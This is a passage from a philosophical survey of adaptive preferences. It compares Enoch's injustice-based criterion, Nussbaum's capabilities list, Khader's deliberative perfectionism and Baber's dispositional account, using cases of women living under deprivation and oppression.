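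Another possible reply treats the activist like the kidnapped pianist. The wrongness of the homophobia may be incidental to his preference, since a man whose house kept flooding might also have learned to value working with his neighbours. This reply creates a problem for Enoch, because the same reasoning implies that Aesop's theft of the grapes doesn't make the fox's preference defective. A storm that put the grapes out of reach would have turned the fox against them just as surely.

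Enoch would do better to say that injustice undermines a preference when it leads people to stop wanting what the injustice denied them. The fox no longer wants grapes that were rightfully his, and the undereating woman no longer wants her fair share of the food. The pianist has gained a new interest but still wants his freedom. The activist has given up on defeating homophobia single-handed, but nobody owed him that, and he still wants the safety and equal treatment he is owed.

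This condition fits those four cases but not that of the brainwashed bigot, who was never entitled to the intolerance he lost. Enoch would have to add that a preference is also compromised if someone instilled it in a way that wronged the person. He would then have two conditions instead of the one he hoped for, but both concern wrongs to the person, so they have more in common than the items on a bare list of bad influences.

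Pettigrew's other counterexample is a society that believes men are naturally wise. It never criticizes or restrains boys, and they grow up with rotten values. Girls have plenty of freedom, but adults criticize and punish them for being selfish, cruel or violent, and the girls come to value these restraints. The society wrongs women by treating them as less autonomous than men and denying that they have a sound moral sense. Still, Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women's good values lack any autonomy.

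The amended criterion gives the answer Pettigrew wants. A girl isn't entitled to be cruel, and stopping her isn't a wrongful way to teach her not to be. The injustice is the belief that she needs these restraints and her brother doesn't. If the society started raising boys the same way, that injustice would end and her values would stay the same.

### A society that satisfies the preferences it instils

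Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's criterion threatens to be circular. Enoch needs to know whether a society is unjust before he can say whether its members' preferences are compromised. But part of what makes a society unjust, Pettigrew suggests, is that people don't get what they want, or get what they want only because their preferences are compromised.

In a hypothetical society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, and the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women become fairly altruistic and men fairly self-centred, neither to an extreme, and nobody's preferences are irrational or bad. Everyone gets a role that suits them perfectly. Two descriptions of this society are each consistent. On the first, the preferences are in order, so the society seems to serve its members well and is hard to call oppressive. On the second, the society is oppressive, so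 the preferences aren't in order and satisfying them doesn't excuse it. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about which description is true, rather than that outsiders would struggle to find out.

Enoch had already ruled out one kind of circularity by saying that the injustice can't consist in the very assault on autonomy it is supposed to explain, though it may consist in an earlier violation of autonomy. He can extend this by defining injustice in terms of rights that people have regardless of their preferences. If everyone has a right to compete for any role, then a society that reserves caring roles for women and all other roles for men is unjust, however content its members are. Enoch would have to conclude that the men's preferences are compromised as well as the women's, which seems reasonable.

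A welfarist who measures justice entirely by satisfied preferences can't give this reply, so Enoch's criterion needs a different theory of justice, and most theories of rights qualify. Pettigrew also claims only that preference satisfaction *partly* determines whether a society is oppressive. Where the other factors settle the question, as when a society starves its girls, the indeterminacy doesn't arise.

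Rights don't remove the difficulty completely, because people can waive many of them. The undereating woman has a right to her dinner, but she can give it away, and if she does so freely, her husband doesn't wrong her by eating it. So whether he wrongs her seems to depend on whether her consent is good, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether somebody has wronged her.

Enoch can avoid this problem by pointing to an earlier injustice. The woman probably got less food than her brothers as a girl, when she was too young for her consent to justify it. That injustice doesn't depend on her later preferences, so it can explain what is wrong with her consent now. The caring society is harder to judge if no role is formally closed and the girls are merely praised more often for kindness. Enoch would have to say whether the extra praise wrongs them, and people who disagree about whether that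 society is oppressive will disagree about this too.

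## Nussbaum's definition by central capabilities

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, and she discounts preferences to go without them. Enoch needs to know whether injustice shaped a woman's preference before he can say whether it is fully her own, but Nussbaum doesn't need that history. She never states this approach as a definition of adaptive preference, so Terlazzo has to reconstruct one from her examples.

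Most of Nussbaum's examples come from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Baber thinks she was only choosing the better of two bad options, but Nussbaum is interested in how Vasanti saw the violence. Vasanti thought it was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She had no idea she had a right not to suffer it. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

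Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong. She knew it wouldn't change, and she didn't waste time wishing it would.

Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently didn't think they were malnourished or living in unhealthy conditions. Afterwards they were far less content and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

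Vasanti had adapted least, because she always wanted the beatings to stop. Jayamma and the village women first had to see that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right to a better one. They don't much resemble Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, since Jayamma, for example, may never have wanted equal pay. Nussbaum follows Sen in also counting as adaptive the preferences of people who have been used to deprivation all their lives.

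### Why correcting preferences isn't enough

Nussbaum places her view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equal and bases political choices on their sum. It implies that if Jayamma accepts her wages, nobody has grounds to change them. Platonism, as Nussbaum uses the word, treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good for them. It would give no weight to the fact that the village women like the changes and wouldn't go back. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that her own list includes things that many women haven't wanted for themselves.

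Few welfarists count every preference as it stands. The economist John Harsanyi counted only "true" preferences, meaning those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that state of mind is. Vasanti was terrified and Jayamma was used to inequality, so presumably neither was in it. But if that state of mind requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi has added values he didn't derive from anyone's preferences.

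The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed keeping only the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", repeated reflection on the facts without praise, pressure or evaluative language. He discussed a wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression and still ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire to save, and that it would weaken once he understood this. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call the desire exaggerated without a view about how much it is reasonable to want. Brandt could answer that an exaggerated desire is simply one that weakens in therapy. But then he can't guarantee that therapy would change Jayamma's mind about her wages, since she may have no facts wrong.

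### The child who wants to fly

On Elster's test, some preferences also look suspect even though people are probably better off for having adapted. A child who wants to fly like a bird learns that she can't and eventually stops wanting to. Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave that up too. Neither change was deliberate character planning, and neither person was free to have what she had wanted, so both preferences look adaptive on Elster's test. Nussbaum concludes that Elster needs an account of what people have a right to expect, which would include fair pay for Jayamma but not being able to fly or being a famous singer.

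The difference can't be explained, without a moral judgement, just by whether other people could have provided what someone stopped wanting. Nobody can give the child wings, while the owner of the kiln could raise Jayamma's wages. But a government could also buy a boat for someone who lost interest in sailing because she couldn't afford one, and hardly anyone thinks it should.

The child is a weaker counterexample to Bruckner, who would ask whether she endorses the change when she reflects on it as an adult. She probably does, so his test gives the right answer. But Jayamma's acceptance of low pay would also pass his test if she endorsed it, so Bruckner and Nussbaum disagree about her case.

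Nussbaum also argues from how people acquire new preferences. The Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organization, showed poor women videos of other poor women doing things like health work. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made some of the videos, said that viewers gained the confidence to try such things themselves. But women can also learn from videos to hide at home, or to believe that they exist to be abused. Nussbaum thinks we call only the SEWA videos progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence. A procedural theorist could object that a video is misleading if it presents women as unable to do health work, but a video could make seclusion look attractive without including anything false.

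Clear reflection may not help either. In Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti", a young man loves and respects his wife. He sees that his parents' cruelty is making her ill, and he knows he could simply leave with her. He obeys his father instead, and she dies. Nussbaum concludes that the husband's habits are as much a part of him as his love, so he has no truer set of preferences underneath them.

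These arguments give good reason to think a test needs some moral content, but Enoch's criterion has some too. The two views differ when nobody is to blame. If a drought alone had caused the village's malnutrition, Enoch might find no autonomy deficit in the women's contentment, but Nussbaum would still discount it. They also differ about a man who comes to prefer a simple life after his brother cheats him out of an inheritance. Enoch may find that preference compromised, but it doesn't meet Nussbaum's definition if the man still has every capability on her list.

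### The list as a filter

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* summarizes the ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- using one's senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education
- emotional attachment to people and things
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a conception of the good
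- affiliation with others, and being treated with equal dignity
- living with concern for animals and the natural world
- play
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

Each capability has a threshold, and institutions should bring everyone up to it. That may not be all that justice requires.

Nussbaum uses her list of central capabilities to decide which preferences count when she asks what a society's basic principles should guarantee. A habituated preference not to have something on the list doesn't count, while an equally habituated preference to have it does. Suppose one woman grew up assuming that she would never read, and doesn't want to. Another grew up surrounded by books and has never questioned her wish to read. Habit explains both preferences, but only the second woman's counts. This makes the view a pure example of a substantive definition,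 because the difference in treatment depends entirely on what each woman wants.

The threshold limits which preferences Nussbaum discounts. A woman with a decent education who doesn't want a doctorate is still above the threshold, so her preference has its normal weight. But a preference that other people should fall below the threshold has no weight. Many men have preferred that women lack property or political rights, and Nussbaum doesn't let those preferences lower what a constitution guarantees to women.

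### Giving up a capability and not using it

Women sometimes leave paid work to return to a traditional life at home, or start wearing a veil again after giving it up. Nussbaum doesn't see this as an objection to her list, because these women are changing what they do with their opportunities and can still choose otherwise. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted that she had stopped veiling but vehemently opposed making the veil compulsory when a political lobby asked for her support. The filter allows Khala's wish to veil, but it would exclude a wish to force veiling on everyone. A religious fast also need not involve an adaptive preference, because the person fasting can still choose to eat.

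Separating these preferences also clarifies the case of the undereating woman. She might want to give her dinner away, or she might think that women should have no claim to an equal share. Only the second preference conflicts with the list. If her neighbours would punish her for eating, she lacks the capability to be well nourished, and anyone's duty to secure it for her remains even if she is content. Once she can safely eat her share, Nussbaum leaves the decision to her, which is less intrusive than condemning every meal she skips.

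The distinction is less useful when a single choice irreversibly destroys a capability. A woman who chooses to have her genitals cut is exercising control over her body, but she may permanently lose some of her capability for sexual satisfaction. Nussbaum can't both respect that choice and secure the capability.

### What it takes to have a capability

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. A basic capability is an undeveloped capacity, such as a baby's capacity for language. An internal capability is a developed ability, such as being able to read. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the external conditions for using it, such as books and time. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities consists of combined capabilities, so a government that builds a library for women who can't read would also need to teach them to read.

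Terlazzo thinks this reading is too simple. She imagines someone raised to think only of his own interests, and argues that he isn't able to care about others, however many people he meets, because he sees no value in it. Similarly, someone who finds sex despicable hardly has the capability for sexual satisfaction, and someone who thinks she is inferior can hardly live as an equal. Terlazzo also cites Nussbaum's warning that inequality can create "emotional barriers" to using an opportunity. She therefore reconstructs an adaptive preference, in Nussbaum's sense, as a failure of internal capability that stops people from properly valuing the central capabilities.

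If Terlazzo is right, the freedom not to use a capability is much narrower than it seemed. A woman can decline an opportunity only if she has it, and on this reading she has it only if she values it. Nussbaum's list would then require people to agree with it after all.

However, the argument does not adequately distinguish being able to value something from actually valuing it. Terlazzo describes internal capability as including "the space to value". A former believer may understand why people pray and still think prayer is worthless. She has the capability to pray, whereas the selfish man may be unable to see why anyone would care about others. Nussbaum's definition requires only the ability to value. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a woman who says sex disgusts her has rejected it or has never been able to see its appeal. Officials who treated every rejection as an inability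 would bring back the result that Terlazzo fears.

### Terlazzo's objection from respect

Terlazzo also argues that Nussbaum's approach gives people only one of two kinds of respect that a state owes them. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's approach allows this, since it forces nobody to vote, study or eat. Secondary recognition respect means treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks a state fails to treat people this way if it adopts the list as the truth about what makes a life human, because it tells everyone who disagrees that they don't understand their own lives.

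She allows individuals to tell each other such things, but holds the state to a stricter standard. Someone can accept the rule that each American state has two senators without believing anything about what is valuable. The Declaration of Independence, however, presents human equality as a truth, which implies that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Terlazzo also draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society must support people's confidence that their plans are worth carrying out. People will find it hard to keep that confidence if their state officially denies that their plans are worthwhile.

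The Declaration is an awkward example for Terlazzo, since many people would want their state to affirm equality even if that offends racists. She says other duties might sometimes outweigh secondary respect, such as post-war Germany's duty to protect the people neo-Nazis targeted, but takes no position on whether they do. The objection is stronger in the case of a woman who sees no value in play, because her mistake, if it is one, is only about her own life, whereas a racist denies other people's standing.

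Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's definition disadvantages deprived people most. Suppose two women both think, after careful reflection, that it is wrong for women to go to school. One grew up in a family that expected girls to be educated, and the other never had the chance. If adaptive preferences require deprivation, only the second woman has one. Even if she later went to school, reconsidered and kept her view, Terlazzo's reconstruction of the definition would still classify her preference as adaptive, because she would still fail to value education. She could lose the label only by changing her mind. The state, which had already failed the second woman, would therefore treat only the first as an authority on her own good.

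Nussbaum could treat the women equally by dropping the condition about deprivation and calling both preferences adaptive. Terlazzo would then object that Nussbaum is judging the preferences by their content alone. Terlazzo prefers to use the list only as a guide to conditions that may have kept people from working out what they want. On that approach, a preference that someone keeps after reflecting in better conditions is no longer adaptive.

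### The political defence

Nussbaum defends the list as a political agreement. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can accept it for their own reasons, without sharing a complete account of the good life. Since the late 1990s she has called the approach a form of political liberalism, following Rawls. She denies that it is paternalistic, and compares it to religious freedom. A state can refuse to impose a religion and still require everyone to respect freedom of conscience. Similarly, a state can guarantee education to people who don't want it, and let them decide what to do with it.

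This is a good defence of the filter as a rule about entitlements. A man who doesn't care about politics keeps his right to vote, which insults him no more than freedom of worship insults an atheist. The state doesn't have to say that voting would improve his life. The filter also treats the two women who oppose female education the same way. Each keeps her own right to an education, and neither can take away anyone else's. The filter doesn't need to call either woman's preference adaptive, so the deprived woman has no such label to get rid of.

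Read this way, the filter picks out only what Begon calls justice-adaptive preferences, which are a poor guide to what people are entitled to. It doesn't show whether satisfying such a preference would be good for the person. Nussbaum also thinks that the defects that make preferences a bad basis for political principles make them a bad measure of how well people are living. She calls some desires "corrupt and mistaken", and according to Terlazzo, she still describes the capabilities as part of what makes a life "fully human". A purely political list doesn't need these claims, and Terlazzo's objection applies to them even if it doesn't defeat the filter.

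### Who writes the list

Nussbaum justifies the list mainly by an intuitive idea of a life worthy of human dignity, which she tests against other moral judgements and rival theories. She also gives some weight to what people want when they are adequately informed and not intimidated, partly because a political agreement that people didn't want would be unlikely to last.

The philosopher Alison Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, doubts that this method gives other people enough say. According to Bessey (2015), in *Humanity, Virtue, Justice*, Jaggar points out that Nussbaum relies on very few substantial conversations with non-Western people outside universities and NGOs, and interprets their views herself. Jaggar also notes that people who start from different intuitions might arrive at a different list that is just as coherent. She worries most that when oppressed people reject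 something on the list, philosophers can dismiss their views as adaptive without questioning their own values. She thinks this is likely to be neocolonial when Western philosophers do it to people in poorer countries.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaggar thinks the main justification for the capabilities should come from discourse ethics, which justifies norms through fair discussion among the people they affect. She does not call for abandoning the capabilities themselves. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* argues that both of Nussbaum's own justifications fail, then develops one based on discourse ethics.

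Nussbaum can reply that other people have already changed her list. She used to give property rights little prominence, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. Women she met in India cared intensely about owning land in their own names, so she gave property a larger place. The capability to live with animals and nature supports her reply less well. Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on adding it, while some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought it a romantic luxury when people were suffering. Nussbaum admits that there is no consensus and that this should lower her confidence, but she still believes that the capability belongs on the list and has kept it there.

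She also argues that people who gain the central capabilities don't want to lose them. Women who learn to read are glad they did, and women who learn to resist domestic violence don't go back to accepting it. Nussbaum takes this as a sign that they have learned something, and haven't just adapted to new conditions. But in the same chapter she cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the endowment effect, the finding that people value the same item more when they already have it. She also observes that pampered people feel an unusually sharp loss when the pampering stops. A husband whose wife has always cooked for him may not want to start cooking. So people's reluctance to give something up is fairly weak evidence that it is a central human good.

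Nussbaum can also explain away some of the evidence against the list too easily. Women in Iran appeared to campaign for restrictions on women in general, and she replies that they are very unlikely to have foreseen how repressive the regime would be. She may well be right, but if she can answer any dissent by saying that the dissenters were badly informed, then no dissent could count as evidence against the list.

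Bessey answers Jaggar by denying that every point of view deserves equal weight. He argues that if there are moral truths that don't depend on what people think, some upbringings may leave people bad at recognizing them, and that nobody has to reconsider the equality of women whenever somebody denies it. This reply is reasonable, but people with a very different list could say that Nussbaum's own upbringing left her bad at recognizing moral truths. The reply also fits badly with her political defence of the list, which asks people to agree on it without first agreeing about moral truth. Bessey himself thinks Nussbaum would have to give up the Rawlsian model of justification.

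The case for the list is stronger for some capabilities than for others. Nussbaum argues that culture can blunt the desires for food, health and security but can't remove them, and she quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who said that no argument can convince a hungry person that she isn't hungry. The village women didn't know that they were malnourished, but they were glad of the improvements. A government can act on that evidence without deciding whether a good life includes contact with animals, another item on the list. Khader responds to disagreements about what a good life includes by building her own definition on a thinner idea of flourishing.

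## Khader's deliberative perfectionism and definitions that combine both criteria

Like Nussbaum in her early work, Serene Khader is a perfectionist. She thinks some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Terlazzo reports that Khader considers Nussbaum's method of drawing up her list elitist, but also thinks Nussbaum was wrong to move away from perfectionism later. In her 2011 book Khader proposes "deliberative perfectionism", in which public institutions start with a rough idea of what people need to live well and work out the details with the people they hope to help.

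### Three conditions

Khader calls the preferences that warrant public concern "inappropriately adaptive", which leaves room for adaptations that nobody needs to worry about. According to the definition that Ann Cudd quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these preferences meet three conditions:

1. They are inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. They formed under conditions that don't support basic flourishing.
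3. "We believe" that people might give them up after scrutinizing them and experiencing conditions that support flourishing better.

Going hungry damages the undereating woman's health, so her preference meets the first condition. It meets the second if she grew up in a place where women got too little to eat. To apply the third, we have to predict what she would want if her family shared its food equally and she thought hard about why she eats last. None of the conditions requires that she formed her preference through an unconscious process, made a mistake in reasoning, or once wanted more food. Khader rejects all of these as marks of adaptive preference, so her definition covers many people who don't resemble Elster's fox.

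Khader (2009) had already argued that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good, and the first condition provides a minimal one. She keeps it vague on purpose, because people with very different religions can agree that hunger and untreated disease are bad for someone, whereas a detailed account would probably carry its author's assumptions. A vague idea of flourishing can't settle whether a woman who lives in seclusion is badly off, but Khader wants local people to help settle that. This partly answers Jaggar's complaint that Nussbaum gave them too little say. But it also relies heavily on a conversation in which one side often controls the money, and a woman who needs a clinic's rations has a good reason to agree with its staff.

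Khader requires only that the preference formed *under* bad conditions, not that the conditions caused it. According to Cudd, Khader avoids the causal claim because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims. The undereating woman may have arrived at her preference partly by thinking about how her mother lived and what she owes her children.

Without a causal claim, though, a coincidence can satisfy the condition. Imagine two boys who start smoking at fourteen because their friends smoke. One lives in a slum and the other in a rich suburb, and both would quit if someone explained the risks to them. If smoking is inconsistent with basic flourishing, only the poor boy's preference is inappropriately adaptive, although his poverty had nothing to do with it. Khader did require a causal relation to oppressive conditions in a 2012 article, quoted in *Political efficacy, respect for agency,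 and adaptive preferences* (Weimer, 2017). But she counted a preference as causally related if, among other possibilities, it would disappear once the person knew more of the facts. The poor boy's preference would, so the new wording doesn't help with this case.

The condition about change depends partly on the observer. An optimistic aid worker and a pessimistic one could classify the same preference differently because they disagree about what the person might do. Khader seems to include the condition because she thinks people generally have a deep desire to flourish. If so, a preference that someone would drop in better circumstances conflicts with something that person already wants.

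Terlazzo thinks that her objection to Nussbaum, that the state shouldn't tell people they misunderstand their own lives, also applies to explicitly perfectionist accounts such as Khader's. It applies with less force because, on Khader's definition, a woman who opposes female education and never had the chance to go to school stops having an adaptive preference once it is clear that she would keep her view in good conditions. But until then, officials treat her view as suspect while accepting the same view from a woman who had that chance, so some unequal treatment remains.

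### From suspicion to a joint decision

Khader's procedure starts with a suspicion that someone's preferences are adaptive. For example, a health worker might visit a household with plenty of grain and find that the mother is badly underweight. Nearly any idea of flourishing includes having enough food, so the worker has reason to ask questions, but not yet to conclude that the mother's preferences are adaptive.

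The worker then talks with the mother about how the family shares its food, what would happen if she took more, and what she thinks a good life involves. The mother may change the worker's mind about flourishing as well as about the diagnosis. For example, the worker may have thought of the mother's standing with her in-laws as mere reputation, and then learn that it protects her in old age.

The workers decide what to change based on what they find. If the mother would gladly eat more but fears her mother-in-law, the workers need to deal with the mother-in-law. If she thinks women's bodies need less food, information may help. If she believes that a good wife goes hungry, they can ask how this belief fits with other things she cares about, such as staying well enough to look after her children.

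It can be difficult to choose the right conditions to change. Many development organizations offer poor women small loans, known as microcredit, and say the loans empower them by giving them income and choices. Critics reply that the loans leave women exposed to exploitation by husbands and multinational corporations. Khader argues that income empowers a woman only if it leads to greater flourishing, and she points to women whose husbands become more violent as the women earn more. Cudd agrees with the principle but dislikes the example, because it makes the woman's prospects depend on how violent men react. She would both raise the woman's income and reduce the violence. Khader's procedure could lead to the same plan if the lender asked the woman about her husband before deciding what to offer.

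Joint deliberation is also Khader's main answer to liberals who object that changing people's preferences is paternalistic, coercive or disrespectful, or that it breaks the harm principle, which permits interference only to prevent harm to others. If the woman helps choose both the aim and the means, it is hard to say that anyone has imposed them on her. Khader answers the charge of cultural imperialism similarly. She argues that her idea of flourishing is too thin to belong to one culture, and that people can find common ground on the rest through respectful discussion.

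### Three diagnostic errors

Khader describes three ways a health worker can misread a reasonable preference. One is psychologizing the structural, which means treating a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone wants all things considered.

Another is misidentifying trade-offs. People make this mistake if they treat flourishing as a single quantity, so that anyone who accepts a serious loss seems not to care about her own good. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband, because refusing would anger him and she depends on him for income and physical safety. A worker who thinks only about HIV may conclude that she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself. But she is giving up some protection for her health to keep other things she needs. Her ranking, from best to worst, is probably:

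1. protected sex, and her husband's support
2. unprotected sex, and her husband's support
3. protected sex, and no support

She can't have the first, so she takes the second. An assertiveness class wouldn't change her ranking or her husband, but a secure income and somewhere safe to live would give her a better option. Her preference would look adapted in Enoch's sense only if she ranked unprotected sex higher even when her husband's support didn't depend on it, because she had never had that option.

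Cudd finds the example odd. She thinks physical security may be the part of flourishing that matters most here, so the woman is choosing the lesser evil by risking death from HIV later to avoid dying of starvation or assault sooner. This explains the choice well enough, but Khader's point about separate goods is still useful to whoever designs the programme, since a woman with a safe income and untreated HIV needs more help.

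The remaining error is confusing difference with deprivation. An official from a country where most old people live alone might visit a grandmother in a crowded family house and decide that she lacks independence, when she may have exactly the company she wants. The official is wrong about what counts as flourishing, so learning more about the grandmother's options wouldn't correct the mistake.

### Selective self-denial

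Khader also rejects what she calls the "adaptive self view", which she attributes to Nussbaum, Sen and Superson among others. On this view, people with adaptive preferences generally don't want what is good for them, or don't feel entitled to it. The view would let a theorist explain why such preferences are harmful without giving a perfectionist account of flourishing. Khader thinks it is false because people who put themselves last in one part of life often don't in another. A woman who eats after everyone else may still hide some of her wages from her husband and insist on seeing a doctor.

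A health worker can use this in practice. The woman already thinks her health is worth a doctor's time, so the worker can ask why it isn't worth a full meal. Cudd accepts that self-denial is selective but doubts that the theorists Khader criticizes missed this. Nussbaum's own example of Vasanti supports Cudd's doubt, since Vasanti always wanted the beatings to stop.

In 2013, Khader returned to the problem of misreading people. Postcolonial feminists had complained that theorists of adaptive preference portray women in poorer countries as "dupes of patriarchy", Uma Narayan's phrase. Khader took this portrayal to be a practical problem as well as an insult. In a paradigm case of adaptive preference, a woman helps to perpetuate her own deprivation because she has absorbed a badly distorted view of what women are owed. In a look-alike case, she behaves the same way for another reason, such as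 a forced trade-off. An aid worker who takes every case to be a paradigm case will try to correct beliefs that some women don't hold. An essay in The Philosopher warns of a related mistake, in which people who equate oppression with a lack of autonomy end up treating poor women as bad judges of what should happen to them.

### Choices that meet the definition too easily

Preferences that only look adaptive can meet Khader's definition too. The woman who risks HIV infection is endangering her health, in conditions that are bad for her, and she would probably insist on protection if she had her own income and a safe home. The people most likely to choose differently when conditions improve are often those who wanted something better all along, so her willingness to change course should count against calling her preference adaptive, but on Khader's definition it counts in favour.

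Khader accepts that someone can act rationally on an inappropriately adaptive preference. Cudd's complaint that these cases involve choices made under bad conditions, with nothing wrong with the preferences, is therefore an objection to the definition itself. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* would exclude forced trade-offs and redefine adaptive preferences as psychological traits. Khader's broader definition is useful at the start of an investigation, when nobody yet knows why a woman is doing something harmful, but it doesn't distinguish cases to investigate from preferences to discount.

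Baber (2017) takes this much further in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defining preference as a disposition to choose. Someone prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* over *y* after due deliberation, with all the relevant information. On this account people can be wrong about their own preferences. A student who has never heard of Sanskrit may sign up for Spanish, although she would have picked Sanskrit if she had known about it. A preference also differs from a desire, meaning a felt craving, so Jayamma, the brick worker, can prefer a better job without longing for one. Baber thinks Jayamma would take a better job at once if it were offered, and has sensibly avoided the frustration of wanting what she believes she can't get.

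If Baber is right, very few preferences could meet Khader's definition. Khader is concerned with preferences that people might give up after scrutiny and experience of better conditions. But if a woman would choose differently once she had thought carefully and knew her options, then in Baber's sense she already preferred the alternative. Khader can at most reply that better conditions do more than inform people. A woman who eats with her husband for a year may come to feel entitled to her share, and no amount of information would have given her that feeling beforehand. In that case her preference has changed, even on Baber's account.

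Baber rereads Nussbaum's evidence along these lines and thinks it very unlikely that the village women in Andhra Pradesh would ever have said they enjoyed malnutrition or disliked clean water. In their experience, things had always been bad and nobody's efforts had made a difference, so they saw no point in getting upset. The government programme taught them what was available and convinced them it was worth asking for.

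For contrast, Baber describes hostages whose preferences did change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, Kristin Ehnmark telephoned the Swedish prime minister from the vault and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. She later became friends with one of them. The hostages did not take the first chance to escape, whereas the women Nussbaum describes took better options once they believed those options were real.

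An aid worker can use this contrast cautiously. If a woman quickly accepts a safe and reliable alternative, she probably already preferred it. If she hesitates, she may have adapted her preferences, or she may have seen other schemes fail, as Baber points out.

Baber concludes that development policy doesn't need a theory of flourishing, because it can aim to satisfy preferences that poor women already have. Khader had argued that this aim would oblige institutions to fulfil people's "deformed preferences". Baber's reply works for preferences that only look adaptive, but not for someone who knows all the facts, has an equal share of food in front of her, and would still rather go hungry. Baber accepts that preferences sometimes adapt, but thinks this is rare among deprived women. Her argument rests mainly on a more charitable reading of interviews conducted by others, which can show that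 Nussbaum's conclusions were hasty but not how common adaptation is.

### People who still reject flourishing

Khader admits that some people do not prefer to flourish, and that these cases are difficult for her theory. Suppose the health worker has done everything right, and the undereating woman, after months of talking the matter over and eating at a table where everyone shared equally, has decided that she prefers to eat as she did before. The worker no longer believes the woman might change, so the woman's preference no longer meets the definition, even though she is still just as thin.

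Khader says a preference that a woman would keep in better conditions is "really" her own. Weimer argues that Khader's perfectionism can't justify leaving such a preference alone. If the only thing wrong with the preference was that it harmed the woman, it is still wrong, because it still harms her. Khader could reply that choosing for oneself is part of flourishing, but it is only one part, and a woman who chooses to starve is still starving. Weimer thinks the natural explanation for leaving her preference alone is that she holds it autonomously, but Khader wanted to avoid that explanation.

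Khader could answer more practically that, since her definition is supposed to pick out preferences that warrant public concern, it should leave out those of people who won't change their minds, because institutions shouldn't direct their efforts at them. This would explain the condition without appealing to autonomy. But institutions would then be leaving the woman alone because they judged that she couldn't be persuaded, rather than out of respect for her decision.

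Cudd suggests that Khader consider how these preferences affect other people. When a woman goes hungry for her husband and sons, she helps sustain a practice that will also affect her daughters. That seems true, and it gives a government a reason to feed the daughters at school and tell them they can expect more. But it is a poor reason to pressure the mother, who contributes very little to the practice compared with those who benefit from it and already suffers most of the harm.

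Khader's definition also doesn't specify when to stop deliberating. A worker who is sure that nobody could really want to go hungry can always believe that one more conversation might succeed. The woman would then remain under suspicion for as long as the worker believed this.

### Adaptive values

It may also be a mistake to treat a person's values the same way as her preferences. Weimer notes that philosophers in this debate generally use "preference" for both desires and values, and Khader's 2012 definition explicitly covers higher-order preferences. But a woman can value something she doesn't prefer in the ordinary sense. She may think a husband is entitled to beat a disobedient wife and still very much want her own husband not to beat her. If she adopted this belief because no wife around her could safely disobey, it is an adaptive value.

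Changing her options can change what she does without changing her value. She may move out when a shelter opens and feel guilty about it. She is also unlikely to treat the value as something to trade. If she thinks obedience is a duty, an offer of money to disobey may strike her as a bribe. It would be better to ask her what her own religion or her idea of a good marriage implies about violence. Khader's definition has room for this kind of discussion because it includes scrutiny as well as better conditions. But Khader would need to add that better conditions alone may do little to change the value, and that a woman who leaves home at the first opportunity hasn't necessarily changed her mind.

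Baber collects survey figures on women's attitudes to wife-beating. In 19 countries, a third or more of women agreed that it can be acceptable, and in Rwanda 96% said it can be justified. But such attitudes can change fast. Between 2003 and 2013, the share of women in Nigeria who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% to 21%, and over a similar period the share in Benin fell from 39% to 10%.

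Baber cites Rani, Bonu and Diop-Sidibé (2004), who found that secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. In many of the countries they studied, women who worked for pay were at least as likely to justify it as women who didn't. This fits the idea that schooling introduces women to other views of marriage, while earning money gives them options without changing their views. But these are correlations, and educated women may differ from other women in many ways. The national declines also don't show that any individual woman changed her mind, because younger women may have replaced older ones in the surveys.

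Baber suspects that many of the women never held the value. The survey asked whether a husband is "justified" in hitting his wife in various situations. A woman who knows no other code of conduct may take this as a question about the local rules and report them correctly. Education would then teach her that a rule can be wrong, rather than persuade her to drop a conviction. If Baber is right, a health worker should find out whether a woman is reporting a norm or defending it before arguing with her.

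### Requiring a defect in autonomy as well

Khader's definition considers flourishing but not autonomy, while Terlazzo's test of live and valuable alternatives considers autonomy but not flourishing. Weimer argues that a definition should consider both. In his view, it has to consider autonomy in order to respect people's agency, and it has to consider whether the preference is bad for the person in order to be useful for fighting oppression.

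Terlazzo's test isn't enough for that purpose, because it also picks out harmless preferences such as the remote villager's love of fishing.

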